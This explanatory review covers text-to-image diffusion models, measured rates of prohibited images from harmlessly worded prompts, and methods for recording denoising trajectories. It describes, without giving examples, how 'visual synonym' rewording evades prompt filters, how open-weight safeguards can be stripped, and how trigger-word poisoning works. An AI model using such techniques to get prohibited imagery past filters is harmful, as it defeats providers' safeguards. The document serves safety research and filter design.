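# Safe-looking prompts and intermediate denoising trajectories in text-to-image diffusion models

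## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image, and what counts as prohibited

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 50 steps, until a picture remains. Much of the research on unsafe images uses the Stable Diffusion models, from Stability AI and its academic partners, and the FLUX.1 models, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Anyone can download versions of both and record what happens at every step. Providers prohibit some kinds of pictures, especially sexual and violent ones, and many enforce the ban by filtering prompts and finished images. But a prompt with no forbidden words can still produce a prohibited picture, so researchers have begun to examine the steps in between.

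### One generation, step by step

First, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The first Stable Diffusion models use the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that a caption and its image receive similar vectors. The encoder runs once, and its output stays the same through every later step.

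Stable Diffusion does all its denoising on a latent, a compressed array that is turned into pixels only at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, in which one network compresses images into latents and a partner network, the decoder, turns latents back into images. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, while its latent in Stable Diffusion is a 64 by 64 grid with four channels, or 16,384 numbers. Generating an image this way takes far less computation, but an unfinished picture must be decoded before anyone can look at it.

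Generation begins with a latent full of random noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so the same seed gives the same starting point every time. Then the loop starts. At each denoising step t, counting down to 1, the backbone (the large network at the centre of the system) takes in the current latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. A formula called the sampler uses the prediction to compute the next, slightly cleaner latent:

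zₜ₋₁ = F(zₜ, ê, t)

Here zₜ is the latent at step t, ê is the predicted noise and F is the sampler. After the last step, the decoder turns z₀ into pixels. The sequence of latents is the generation's trajectory. Researchers also use "trajectory" for the sequence of activations, the intermediate numbers inside the backbone.

The backbone learns to predict noise from examples in which the answer is known. During training, developers take the latent x of a real image, draw random noise e, and mix the two:

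zₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · e

The number a depends only on the step. During generation, it rises from near 0, where the latent is almost pure noise, to near 1, where the latent is almost pure image. At a = 0.01, the image has a weight of 0.1 and the noise about 0.995. At a = 0.5, both have a weight of about 0.71, and at a = 0.99, the image has a weight of about 0.995 and the noise 0.1. The backbone receives the mixture and the step number, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true e.

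Given a prediction of the noise, F can solve the same formula for x. This yields the clean-image estimate, which is the model's prediction of the finished picture. In the DDIM sampler, which *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) presented, F then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise again, in the proportions of the next step. The new latent contains a little more image and a little less noise.

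The general formula in "Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models" also has a term for fresh random noise at each step. When that term is zero, as in DDIM itself, the starting latent fully determines the image for a given model, prompt and settings. When it is nonzero, as in the older DDPM sampler, two runs from the same starting latent can produce different images. If two prompts share a seed and a deterministic sampler, every difference between their trajectories comes from the text. If the seeds differ, or the sampler adds fresh noise that the researcher has not also fixed, part of the difference is due to chance.

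### Guidance

With this loop alone, a model tends to follow its prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to tighten the connection. During training they drop the description at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a description and without. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler receives a combination of them:

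guided ê = (1 + w) · ê(with prompt) − w · ê(without prompt)

At w = 0 this is the ordinary prediction. A larger w pushes the latent further in the direction that the prompt shifts the prediction. Ho and Salimans tested the method on models that generate images of a named class of object, and found that stronger guidance improved individual images but reduced variety. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

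*A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula in a second form: ê(without prompt) + s · (ê(with prompt) − ê(without prompt)). The two forms are identical when s = 1 + w, and the "guidance scale" in most software is s. At a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the sampler multiplies the prompt's effect on each prediction by 7.5. This amplifies everything the model associates with the wording, including associations the user never intended.

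### Attention and attention heads

The prompt reaches the picture through a mechanism called attention. In a cross-attention layer, the backbone computes a query vector for every position in the image grid, and a key vector and a value vector for every token of the prompt. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the position the weighted average of the values:

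attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query or key vector, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the prompt asks for a cat on a sofa, the positions where the cat is forming can draw mostly on the value for "cat". Self-attention layers use the same formula but compute Q, K and V from the image alone, so each position in the image can use information from the others.

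Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, with separately learned weights, and each copy is called an attention head. In *AEGIS*, a study of harmlessly worded prompts that produce nudity or gore, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a layer's output as a sum of one vector per head. A researcher can therefore measure what a single head contributes at a given step, or change that contribution without changing the others.

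### How FLUX.1 differs

FLUX.1, which appeared in August 2024, keeps the latent, the loop and the decoder but changes most of what happens inside. Black Forest Labs had not released official technical documentation when Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the public source code. The main differences from the early Stable Diffusion models are these:

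| | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | U-Net: convolutions plus attention layers | Transformer with about 12 billion parameters |
| Prediction at each step | Noise, as a rule | Velocity |
| Channels in the latent | 4 | 16 |
| Text encoder | CLIP, or its open copy OpenCLIP | T5 for each token, CLIP for the prompt as a whole |
| Route from text to image | Cross-attention to fixed text vectors | Joint attention, in which text and image update each other |

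Velocity belongs to a training method called flow matching. FLUX.1 uses a variant, rectified flow, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3. It replaces the square roots of the older mixture with a straight line:

zₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · e

The backbone predicts the velocity e − x, which points from image to noise, and the sampler moves the latent a short distance in the opposite direction. Subtracting t times the predicted velocity from zₜ gives the clean-image estimate, so both families of model provide this estimate.

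The line is straight for each training pair of image and noise, but the trajectory of an actual generation can bend, because the same noisy latent could come from many different images and the predicted velocity is an average over them. Greenberg runs FLUX.1-dev, the downloadable research version, for 50 steps. A faster version, FLUX.1-schnell, can generate an image in a few steps or even one, so it produces few or no intermediate states to inspect.

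Two details cause trouble when researchers carry a method from one family to the other. First, FLUX.1-dev's developers trained it to imitate the already guided output of a sister model, so it takes the guidance strength as an input and its standard loop computes no separate prediction without the prompt. Second, papers number the time steps in different directions. Esser and colleagues put noise at t = 1 and the image at t = 0, while Greenberg describes the method with noise at t = 0 and the image at t = 1. Here "early" means close to noise and "late" means close to the finished image.

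### What "prohibited" means in practice

A provider or a research team writes a policy that lists forbidden kinds of content, and a detector, usually another neural network, decides whether an image contains any of them. Researchers count an image as unsafe if the detector flags it, and the unsafe rate is the share of images flagged. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) state in *No Safe Dose* that "unsafe" in their work is an operational label defined by the detectors' categories and decision rules, distinct from any legal definition of illegal content. They add that a model can be safe under a policy that covers only unlawful material and unsafe under a broader one.

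Four detectors come up again and again:

- NudeNet looks for body parts, draws a box around each one it finds, and attaches a label and a confidence score. The researcher chooses which labels count and how high the score must be. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5.
- Q16 takes its name from a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. It compares an image's CLIP vector with two learned reference vectors, one for inappropriate content and one for acceptable content.
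- The Stable Diffusion safety checker comes with the model. It compares the CLIP vector of the finished image with a stored list of mostly sexual concepts, and blanks the image if any match is too close.
- LlavaGuard is a vision-language model, which takes in an image together with a written policy and returns a verdict and a category. Its nine categories cover hate and harassment, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies.

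The share of images counted as unsafe depends heavily on the detector. Friedrich and colleagues ran four detectors on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, ShieldGemma 1.7%, the Stable Diffusion safety checker 2.4% and LlamaGuard-3 12.8%. On images generated by the models they then trained, the detectors' rates differed by about a factor of two, but with all four, models trained on more unsafe images had higher rates of unsafe output. Differences in policy and strictness explain much of the gap, though detectors also make clear mistakes.

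An unsafe rate is hard to interpret without knowing which detector produced it, and two rates are comparable only if they come from the same detector, even within a single study. Huang and colleagues use NudeNet for nudity and a different classifier for violence, so comparing their figures doesn't establish which kind of content is easier to elicit.

### Four kinds of "benign" prompt

The word "benign" is as ambiguous as "unsafe". It often refers to a prompt in which the user wants a harmless picture and describes one. An example is a caption from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

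A request for a battlefield or an operating theatre is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how much injury the picture should show. The amount shown then depends on the model's training images and on the seed, regardless of what the prompt's author intended.

In other papers, the user who writes the "benign" prompt is trying to get past a filter. One way is to use a visual synonym, which is harmless wording for something that looks like a prohibited thing. Huang and colleagues count a case as successful when the text encoder places the prompt closer to a harmless prompt than to an explicit one, but the resulting image still moves towards the prohibited content. A user who wants exactly what the words describe could write the same prompt, and a filter that checks only the text cannot tell the two users apart.

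Finally, someone may have tampered with the model's weights or text encoder so that certain harmless prompts, typically those containing a chosen trigger word, produce prohibited images. An unmodified copy of the model would produce harmless images from the same prompts.

All four are safe-looking prompts because their wording names no prohibited content, but their results should not be combined into one statistic. A high unsafe rate on visual synonyms is not evidence that ordinary users often encounter prohibited images, and results from a tampered model are poor evidence of how an intact one behaves.

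### Where the filters sit

*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing safeguards by when they act. Prompt filters run before the first denoising step. Some look for keywords, and others classify the text or its encoded form. They use little compute, and refusing a prompt at this point saves all the compute needed to generate the image. But they check a description rather than an image, so catching a visual synonym would require predicting how a particular model will draw it.

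Output filters run after the decoder and examine the picture itself, so clever wording in the prompt does not directly help against them. But by then the system has done the computation for every step and the prohibited image exists, even if the user never receives it. With open-weight models, as Friedrich and colleagues mention, whoever downloads the model can also strip out safeguards that act at generation time.

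The denoising loop runs between these two checkpoints. Rerunning the prompt filter during the loop would give the same result because the prompt hasn't changed. Output filters are designed for clean images, and Yang and colleagues report that conventional image classifiers perform close to random guessing on noisy intermediate ones. In-generation detection instead uses a classifier to examine the predicted noise, the clean-image estimate or another intermediate signal while the image is forming, and stops the generation if the signal looks unsafe.

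## How often safe-looking prompts give prohibited images, and why

Published unsafe rates for prompts that name nothing prohibited range from about 1% to 98%, mostly because of how researchers chose the prompts. Ordinary requests have the lowest rates, and harmful requests reworded to look harmless have the highest.

### Ordinary requests

The most controlled measurement comes from *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model design repeatedly, changing only the training images. The model has 1.2 billion parameters and uses rectified flow, as FLUX.1 does. They started with the 7.94 million images mentioned earlier, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of these, or 1.2%. One version left out the flagged images, and two others repeated them until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. They also built three smaller collections to separate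 the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of their number.

Each finished model drew one picture for each of 10,000 test prompts. Of these, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they aimed to elicit prohibited content. LlavaGuard flagged the following shares of the results:

| Unsafe share of training images | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
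| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

The rate of flagged images from safe prompts showed no upward trend as the share of unsafe training images rose. The model whose training images were almost one-tenth unsafe did no worse than the model trained on none. Across all seven models, LlavaGuard flagged 71 of 7,000 images from safe prompts, with rates for single models between 0.5% and 1.5%. Friedrich and colleagues consider a rate of about 1% to be detector noise, so many of the 71 may be false alarms. The test is too small to rule out a modest effect, since ten flagged images in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

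Nine in ten of the prompts are adversarial, so the overall rise from 16.6% to 26.4% is a poor guide to everyday use. Friedrich and colleagues also give no separate rate for adversarial prompts that avoid prohibited words, so their experiment doesn't show how often such prompts produce prohibited images.

### Prompts collected from users

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images for each prompt, and at least one of two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, flagged 39% of the images. The rate ranged from 34% for both harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

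The 39% figure overestimates how often harmlessly worded prompts produce prohibited images. Schramowski and colleagues put the detectors' false alarm rate at roughly 9%. At that rate, if the detectors missed no prohibited images, the true share would be closer to 33%.

A bigger problem is that the I2P prompts were chosen by the images they had produced. They come from Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, and are the prompts behind the top 250 images for each of 26 keywords and phrases on prohibited themes. Lexica's search engine compared the keyword with the picture, so each prompt had already produced something that resembled prohibited content. The toxicity score is also a weak test of harmless wording, because it measures hostile or abusive language and a calm description of a wound can pass. Huang and colleagues even use a selection from I2P as their explicit prompts.

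Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied a stricter test of wording. They too collected prompts from Lexica, but deleted every prompt that contained a term from a list of prohibited words. More than 2,000 prompts remained, and they became part of a test set called ImplicitBench. Each model generated four images per prompt, and an image counted as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it:

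| Model | Unsafe images |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30% |
| Midjourney | 27% |
| DALL-E 3 | 18% |
| DALL-E 2 | 13% |

The last three are commercial services with safeguards, which evidently let many of these images through. The figures are from early 2024 and can't be applied to the companies' current versions. They also depend on combining the detectors. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model's own safety checker flagged only 14% of images.

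*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public competition that asked people to look for failures. Participants typed prompts, saw up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted the images they considered harmful. Five professional raters then judged each submission. In 657 cases, most of the raters and a set of automatic text classifiers all rated the prompt safe. The raters judged 64% of the images from those prompts unsafe.

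The 64% mainly measures how often the raters agreed with the participants. It is not a failure rate, because participants tried about 12,000 different prompts, submitted only about 1,240, and had already picked out the worst image. The two groups disagreed most about stereotypes. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 images, but a majority of raters confirmed only three.

In about a third of all submissions to the competition, the text classifiers passed a prompt that the raters did not consider safe. The raters judged 87% of the images from those prompts unsafe, compared with 64% when they also considered the prompt safe. People often recognised what a prompt was hinting at when the classifiers did not. A study that selects safe-looking prompts with a keyword list or a classifier will therefore include some that a human moderator would have stopped.

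### Disguised requests

The highest rates come from visual synonyms. To build their test set, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts, replacing the prohibited words with visual synonyms. This gave 89 prompts aimed at nudity and 121 aimed at bloody violence. With no added defence, the unsafe rates were as follows:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev |
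|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, visual synonyms | 98% | 54% | 85% |
| Nudity, explicit prompts from I2P | 45% | 33% | 37% |
| Violence, visual synonyms | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| Violence, explicit prompts from I2P | 13% | 12% | 13% |

In all six comparisons, the harmless wording produced more flagged images than the explicit wording, but the two groups of prompts differ in more than their wording. The visual synonyms started as requests for a prohibited image. The I2P prompts are whatever users typed, and the prohibited element may be a small part of a crowded scene. A fair test would compare each disguised prompt with its original, which the table doesn't do. The table does show that prompts without the prohibited words still produce many prohibited images.

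The nudity figures also use a broad definition, since Huang and colleagues set NudeNet to count exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as genitals. The test sets are small too. The 85% for FLUX.1-dev matches 76 flagged images out of 89, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

Openly harmful prompts don't always produce harmful images. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) turned news captions into openly violent, sexual or hateful prompts and gave them to five downloadable models with the external filters off. People rated 1,500 of the images and found harmful content in 89% of those from gore prompts, 48% from sexual prompts and 35% from self-harm prompts.

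### From 1% to above 90%

The main results line up roughly by how hard the researchers selected for failure:

| Prompts | Models | Judge | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts (Friedrich and colleagues) | Seven trained for the study | LlavaGuard | 0.5–1.5% |
| User prompts without listed words (Yang and colleagues) | Six public models | Two detectors | 13–33% |
| Adversarial prompts (Friedrich and colleagues) | Seven trained for the study | LlavaGuard | 18–29% |
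| User prompts found through their images (Schramowski and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Q16 and NudeNet | 39% |
| Visual synonyms for violence (Huang and colleagues) | Three public models | Violence classifier | 51–65% |
| Visual synonyms for nudity (Huang and colleagues) | Three public models | NudeNet | 54–98% |

The models and judges differ from row to row, so the exact gaps between rows mean little. The two rows from Friedrich and colleagues give the cleanest comparison because they share the same models and detector. Switching from safe to adversarial prompts raises the rate from about 1% to between 18% and 29%. Changing the training images from entirely clean to 9.6% unsafe raises the rate by about 11 points on adversarial prompts and has no measurable effect on safe ones.

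The choice of detector can matter just as much. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 45%, 34% and 1.6% for one automated testing method on Stable Diffusion 3.5, depending on the detector. The Q16 detector flags some harmless pictures. The moderation tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed many images that people had rated harmful.

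None of these studies samples the everyday prompts of a commercial service's customers, so the table doesn't show how often those customers receive sexual or violent images they didn't ask for. That rate depends on their mix of prompts and the provider's filters. The safe prompts from Friedrich and colleagues are the closest substitute, but they were tested on small research models without filters.

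### The same words with a different seed

Chance partly explains any single bad image. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of their test prompts and generated 16 images for each, with a different seed every time, using the model trained on no flagged images. None of the 16 images was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, some were for 40%, and all were for 2%. The prompts came from the full test set, which includes unsafe prompts and is nine-tenths adversarial, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary requests produce unsafe images.

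For the 40% in the middle, the same prompt can give a safe or an unsafe image depending on the starting noise, so no check of the text alone can be right every time. A prompt filter has to block both kinds of image or allow both. A check during or after generation can, in principle, tell them apart.

Chance also affects how to read a benchmark. If a prompt gives an unsafe image with probability p, and the seeds are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe image in n attempts is

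1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When each attempt has a 15% chance of giving a prohibited image (p = 0.15), close to the average in this test, four attempts include at least one such image 48% of the time, and sixteen do so 93% of the time. A study that draws one image per prompt can therefore estimate the share of unsafe images well but still badly undercount the prompts that can produce one. In practice, prompts often get more than one attempt, because many services show several images at once and dissatisfied users try again.

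### What the training images contribute

A model can draw an injury or a naked body more easily if it has seen examples in training, and an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues confirms that these examples matter. Raising the unsafe share of the training images from 0% to 5% added 8.9 percentage points to the overall unsafe rate, but raising it further to 9.6% added less than one more point.

Because results vary by chance between training runs, the team trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and tested every copy with five sets of seeds. Rates for the clean (0%) models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, compared with an average of 21.8% for the 1.2% models. The difference remains on average, but comparing just one run of each could have hidden or doubled it by chance.

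The share of unsafe images in the training data matters more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues placed the same 96,000 flagged images in a collection of 7.94 million and in one of 1 million. The model trained on the larger collection produced 20.6% unsafe images, and the one trained on the smaller collection produced 26.2%. When they shrank the whole collection to 1 million but kept the unsafe share at 1.2%, the rate was 21.5%, close to that of the first model. Removing a given fraction of the unsafe images should therefore help about as much in a large collection as in a smaller one, at least between 1 and 8 million images.

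Some kinds of prohibited content depend more on training examples than others. Weapons or drugs appeared in 37.5% of the flagged training images, but that category's share of the output rose by only 0.8 points between the cleanest and the most contaminated model. Nudity appeared in 27.9% of the flagged images, and its share rose by 2.4 points. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the overall level of contamination. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must learn what a naked body or a wound looks like. They think hatefulness depends instead on a scene's context, which may come through the text encoder.

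The visual-synonym results fit this pattern. Schramowski and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the version just before 2.1, filtered sexual images out of its training data. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the nudity rate falls from 98% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 54% with 2.1, while the violence rate falls only from 65% to 51%. The text encoder also changed between these versions, so the drop in nudity can't all be attributed to the filtering.

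A model can also learn from its training images to associate ordinary words with prohibited content. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion short prompts that paired one of 50 countries with a neutral word for the human figure. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. They then looked up the 100 training images closest to each phrase. An average of 22% showed explicit nudity across the 50 countries, compared with 90% for Japan. Safe prompts can therefore average 1% prohibited images even if a few phrases like these produce far more.

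Other harmless wording can produce prohibited images for similar reasons. In ImplicitBench, the riskier prompts tended to contain specialist terms for artistic styles, very detailed descriptions of body parts, or words with more than one meaning. Quaye and colleagues found that models often ignored negation and drew what the prompt said to leave out. They also found that some settings described in prompts led to nudity even when the prompts didn't mention it. These are failures of interpretation, and users can run into them without trying to bypass safeguards.

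### What remains after filtering

Even the model trained on no flagged images had an unsafe rate of 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues tested three possible explanations, but none fully explained it.

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, so the team rebuilt the collection using only pictures that all four of their detectors classified as safe. This removed a further 14.7%, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. In the original clean collection, only 1.0% of the images were flagged by at least two of the other three detectors. Missed images therefore seem to explain a small part of the remaining unsafe rate.

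Hidden flaws in training pictures made by other generators do not seem to explain the unsafe images. A model trained on 1.49 million real photographs, filtered in the same way, did worse, with 23.1% of its images unsafe.

The remaining possible cause was the text encoder, which in the standard model is T5-Gemma, a language model from Google. Replacing it with CLIP lowered the rate of prohibited images to 14.7%, and replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP whose developers retrained it to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered it to 9.6%. CLIP and SafeCLIP share an architecture, so the 5.1-point difference is the best estimate of the safety training's effect. Changing the encoder clearly affects the rate, although deleting a single "unsafe" direction from the encoded prompts made no difference.

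Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the backbone can assemble unsafe pictures from parts learned from safe ones. This is plausible, because a model that has learned skin from portraits and poses from sports photographs could combine them into something that neither collection contained. But they reached this conclusion by elimination and did not observe the backbone doing it.

Detector error probably accounts for some of the rest. The clean model's rate was 9.2% with two of the other detectors and 19.3% with ShieldGemma. LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of the clean model's pictures a quarter of the way through training, but only about 16% by the end. The model had seen no flagged images in between, so it can't have unlearned them. LlavaGuard may mistake some malformed pictures from a partly trained model for unsafe ones. Friedrich and colleagues report such mistakes elsewhere. When they fine-tuned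 one model for too long, its pictures broke down into artefacts that set off the detector.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, specialised collection, can make a model less safe even when the new data is clean. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four detectors classified as safe, and the share of unsafe images rose for every model. For the clean model, it rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%. A much shorter round of fine-tuning gave the same increase, so artefacts from overlong training are unlikely to be the cause. For the SafeCLIP version, the share rose by 9.4 points, to about 19%.

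The models can hardly have learned any prohibited content from the new images. Friedrich and colleagues think it more likely that the models became better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including pictures of things they could previously draw only badly. If so, the original models seemed safe partly because they drew prohibited content badly. A developer who filters the training data and then improves the model's image quality should measure its unsafe rate again.

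Deliberate tampering, or poisoning, can also make safe-looking prompts give prohibited images. A poisoned model could have a very high unsafe rate on its trigger phrase but an ordinary rate on a general test. Poisoning is not needed to explain the results from the strictly filtered collection, because poisoning through the training images requires prohibited pictures, and four detectors had screened those out. A downloaded model of unknown origin can be checked by running the same prompts and seeds through an official copy.

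### Why newer models can score worse

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their test prompts through 17 downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year, and its rank correlation with release date was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every newer model scored worse than every older one. The rates for hate and self-harm images rose fastest, while the rate for nudity stayed flat, perhaps because developers concentrate their filtering on nudity.

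The 17 models differ in size, training data, developers and safety policies, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the trend. Size alone is unlikely to explain it. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled their own model to 3.6 billion parameters, the unsafe rate with clean data was 16.3%, almost the same as before. They suggest that the newer models' greater capability and realism could raise the rate even if safeguards have not weakened.

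*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a study of how well models understand their prompts, supports that suggestion. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models, which can process and generate both text and images in one system. They switched off all external safeguards and used 1,184 prompts that earlier researchers had chosen to elicit unsafe images. The diffusion models produced unsafe images less often throughout. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, they averaged 28% and 20% unsafe images, while the multimodal models ranged from 30% to 61%.

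Much of the difference came from garbled images, such as those with stray lettering or black patches. Leng and colleagues took 50 unsafe prompts with complicated or slangy wording and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled images for 80% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, so the unsafe words were evidently not the problem. The detector classified 99.4% of the garbled images from unsafe prompts as safe, which lowered the measured rate. When the team translated the long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because they could not follow them.

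A low unsafe rate can mean that a model avoids prohibited content or that it misinterpreted the prompt. A study can distinguish the two by also reporting how many images show anything recognisable. The effect of better prompt understanding is harder to predict for visual synonyms, because a more capable model might produce the implied prohibited image more reliably, or it might draw the harmless thing that the words describe. The rates from Huang and colleagues don't show which effect is stronger, since FLUX.1-dev, the newest of their three models, falls between the two older ones for both nudity and violence.

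## How trajectories are recorded and compared

Unsafe rates describe only the prompts and the final images. To study what happens in between, researchers save some of the model's internal values at every denoising step, then reduce them to a single score per step, usually a similarity or a distance. The results depend on which values they save and how they score them. Two generations can look nearly identical in one record and clearly different in another, and some score curves have the same shape regardless of the prompt.

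### What researchers record

The simplest way to record a trajectory is to save the latent at each step. In Stable Diffusion 1, each latent contains 16,384 numbers, so a 50-step run produces about 820,000, which take up little storage. In the early steps, though, nearly all of the latent is noise from the seed, unrelated to the prompt.

The predicted noise has the same size as the latent. With guidance, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt isolates what the text contributes at that latent.

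Activations are much larger than latents. In Stable Diffusion 1, a layer that works at the latent's full resolution outputs 64 × 64 × 320 numbers, or 1.3 million, per step. Researchers therefore save only a few layers or keep summary statistics. They can also save each attention head's contribution. A backbone with 256 heads, run for 50 steps, produces 12,800 contributions to compare between two prompts. In a small sample, some of these will separate safe prompts from unsafe ones by chance, so researchers need to choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.

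The prompt's influence is easier to see in some records than in others. *MG-Cache* (Chen, Xu and Li, 2026) measured how much different parts of HunyuanVideo, a video generator that uses the same kind of denoising loop, change from one step to the next. The aim was to speed the model up by reusing results from earlier steps. The amount of change in the backbone's final output varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. For three layers inside the backbone, the standard deviation was between 33% and 42% of the mean. These measurements come from a small batch of prompts on a video model, so the exact figures may not apply to image models.

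### The clean-image estimate

The clean-image estimate is the easiest record to interpret, because a person or an ordinary image classifier can look at it after decoding. The backbone's noise prediction ê and the mixing formula from training give

x̂ = (zₜ − √(1 − a) · ê) / √a

Here a is again the share of the latent's variance that comes from the image. Suppose that a = 0.25, one coordinate of the latent is 0.90, and the backbone predicts 0.60 for the noise in that coordinate. Then √a is 0.5 and √(1 − a) is 0.866, so the estimate is (0.90 − 0.866 × 0.60) / 0.5 = 0.76. If the true noise was 0.70, the correct value is 0.59, so an error of 0.10 in the predicted noise causes an error of 0.17 in the image estimate.

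In general, the formula multiplies noise errors by √((1 − a)/a):

| a | Multiplier for noise errors |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 |

Guidance further magnifies the prompt's effect on the estimate. At a guidance scale of 7.5 and a = 0.01, any difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise becomes about 75 times larger in an estimate that uses the guided prediction. A study should therefore report which prediction it used.

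Early estimates are also inaccurate in flow-matching models such as FLUX.1. Their estimate, zₜ − t · v, does not amplify errors in the velocity v, because t is never more than 1. But those errors are large in the early steps, because the velocity depends directly on the finished image, which the backbone cannot yet predict accurately. In both families, the prediction is an average over many possible images, so an early estimate is blurry even when the backbone works perfectly.

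*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) describes early estimates as lacking fine detail but showing the overall layout. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) measured how quickly the estimate approaches the finished picture. They decoded the estimate every five steps and compared its CLIP vector with that of the final image. The similarity rose throughout the run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. It passed 0.90 by t = 15, counting down from 50, and 0.95 by t = 10.

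These figures need a baseline for comparison, because the CLIP vectors of unrelated images also tend to be somewhat similar. A similarity of 0.90 is also an average over the whole picture, so an estimate can match the final image in subject, setting and colours but still lack a small prohibited detail.

### What has to stay the same

A difference between two trajectories can be attributed to the wording only if they share a seed and any noise that the sampler adds later. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) holds both constant when comparing images from separately trained models. Each pair of prompts should also be run with several seeds to support a general conclusion.

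The sampler and the number of steps must match too. Huang and colleagues use 50 DDIM steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the *Test-Time Scaling* study uses 28 steps. After ten steps, the 28-step run is 36% complete and the 50-step run is 20% complete. Plotting results against a instead of the step number makes these runs easier to compare. On the standard noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1, a is roughly 0.06 a quarter of the way through a 50-step run, 0.3 halfway and 0.7 at three-quarters, so the latent is mostly noise for more than half the run.

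A higher guidance scale multiplies the difference between two prompts at every step, so their trajectories can separate faster even if the model represents both prompts equally well. The *Test-Time Scaling* study uses a scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium.

### Similarity to an anchor run

Most comparisons use cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers u and v, it is

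cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vector lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Huang and colleagues compare each prompt with an anchor prompt, a short, explicit description of the prohibited content. They run the model on both and compute, for every layer l and step t,

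S(l, t) = cos(activation for the tested prompt, activation for the anchor prompt)

They then repeat the calculation for single attention heads, using each head's contribution to its layer's output. The result is a map of where and when a generation resembles the anchor's. The formula doesn't require the two runs to share a seed, so anyone repeating the experiment has to decide whether they should.

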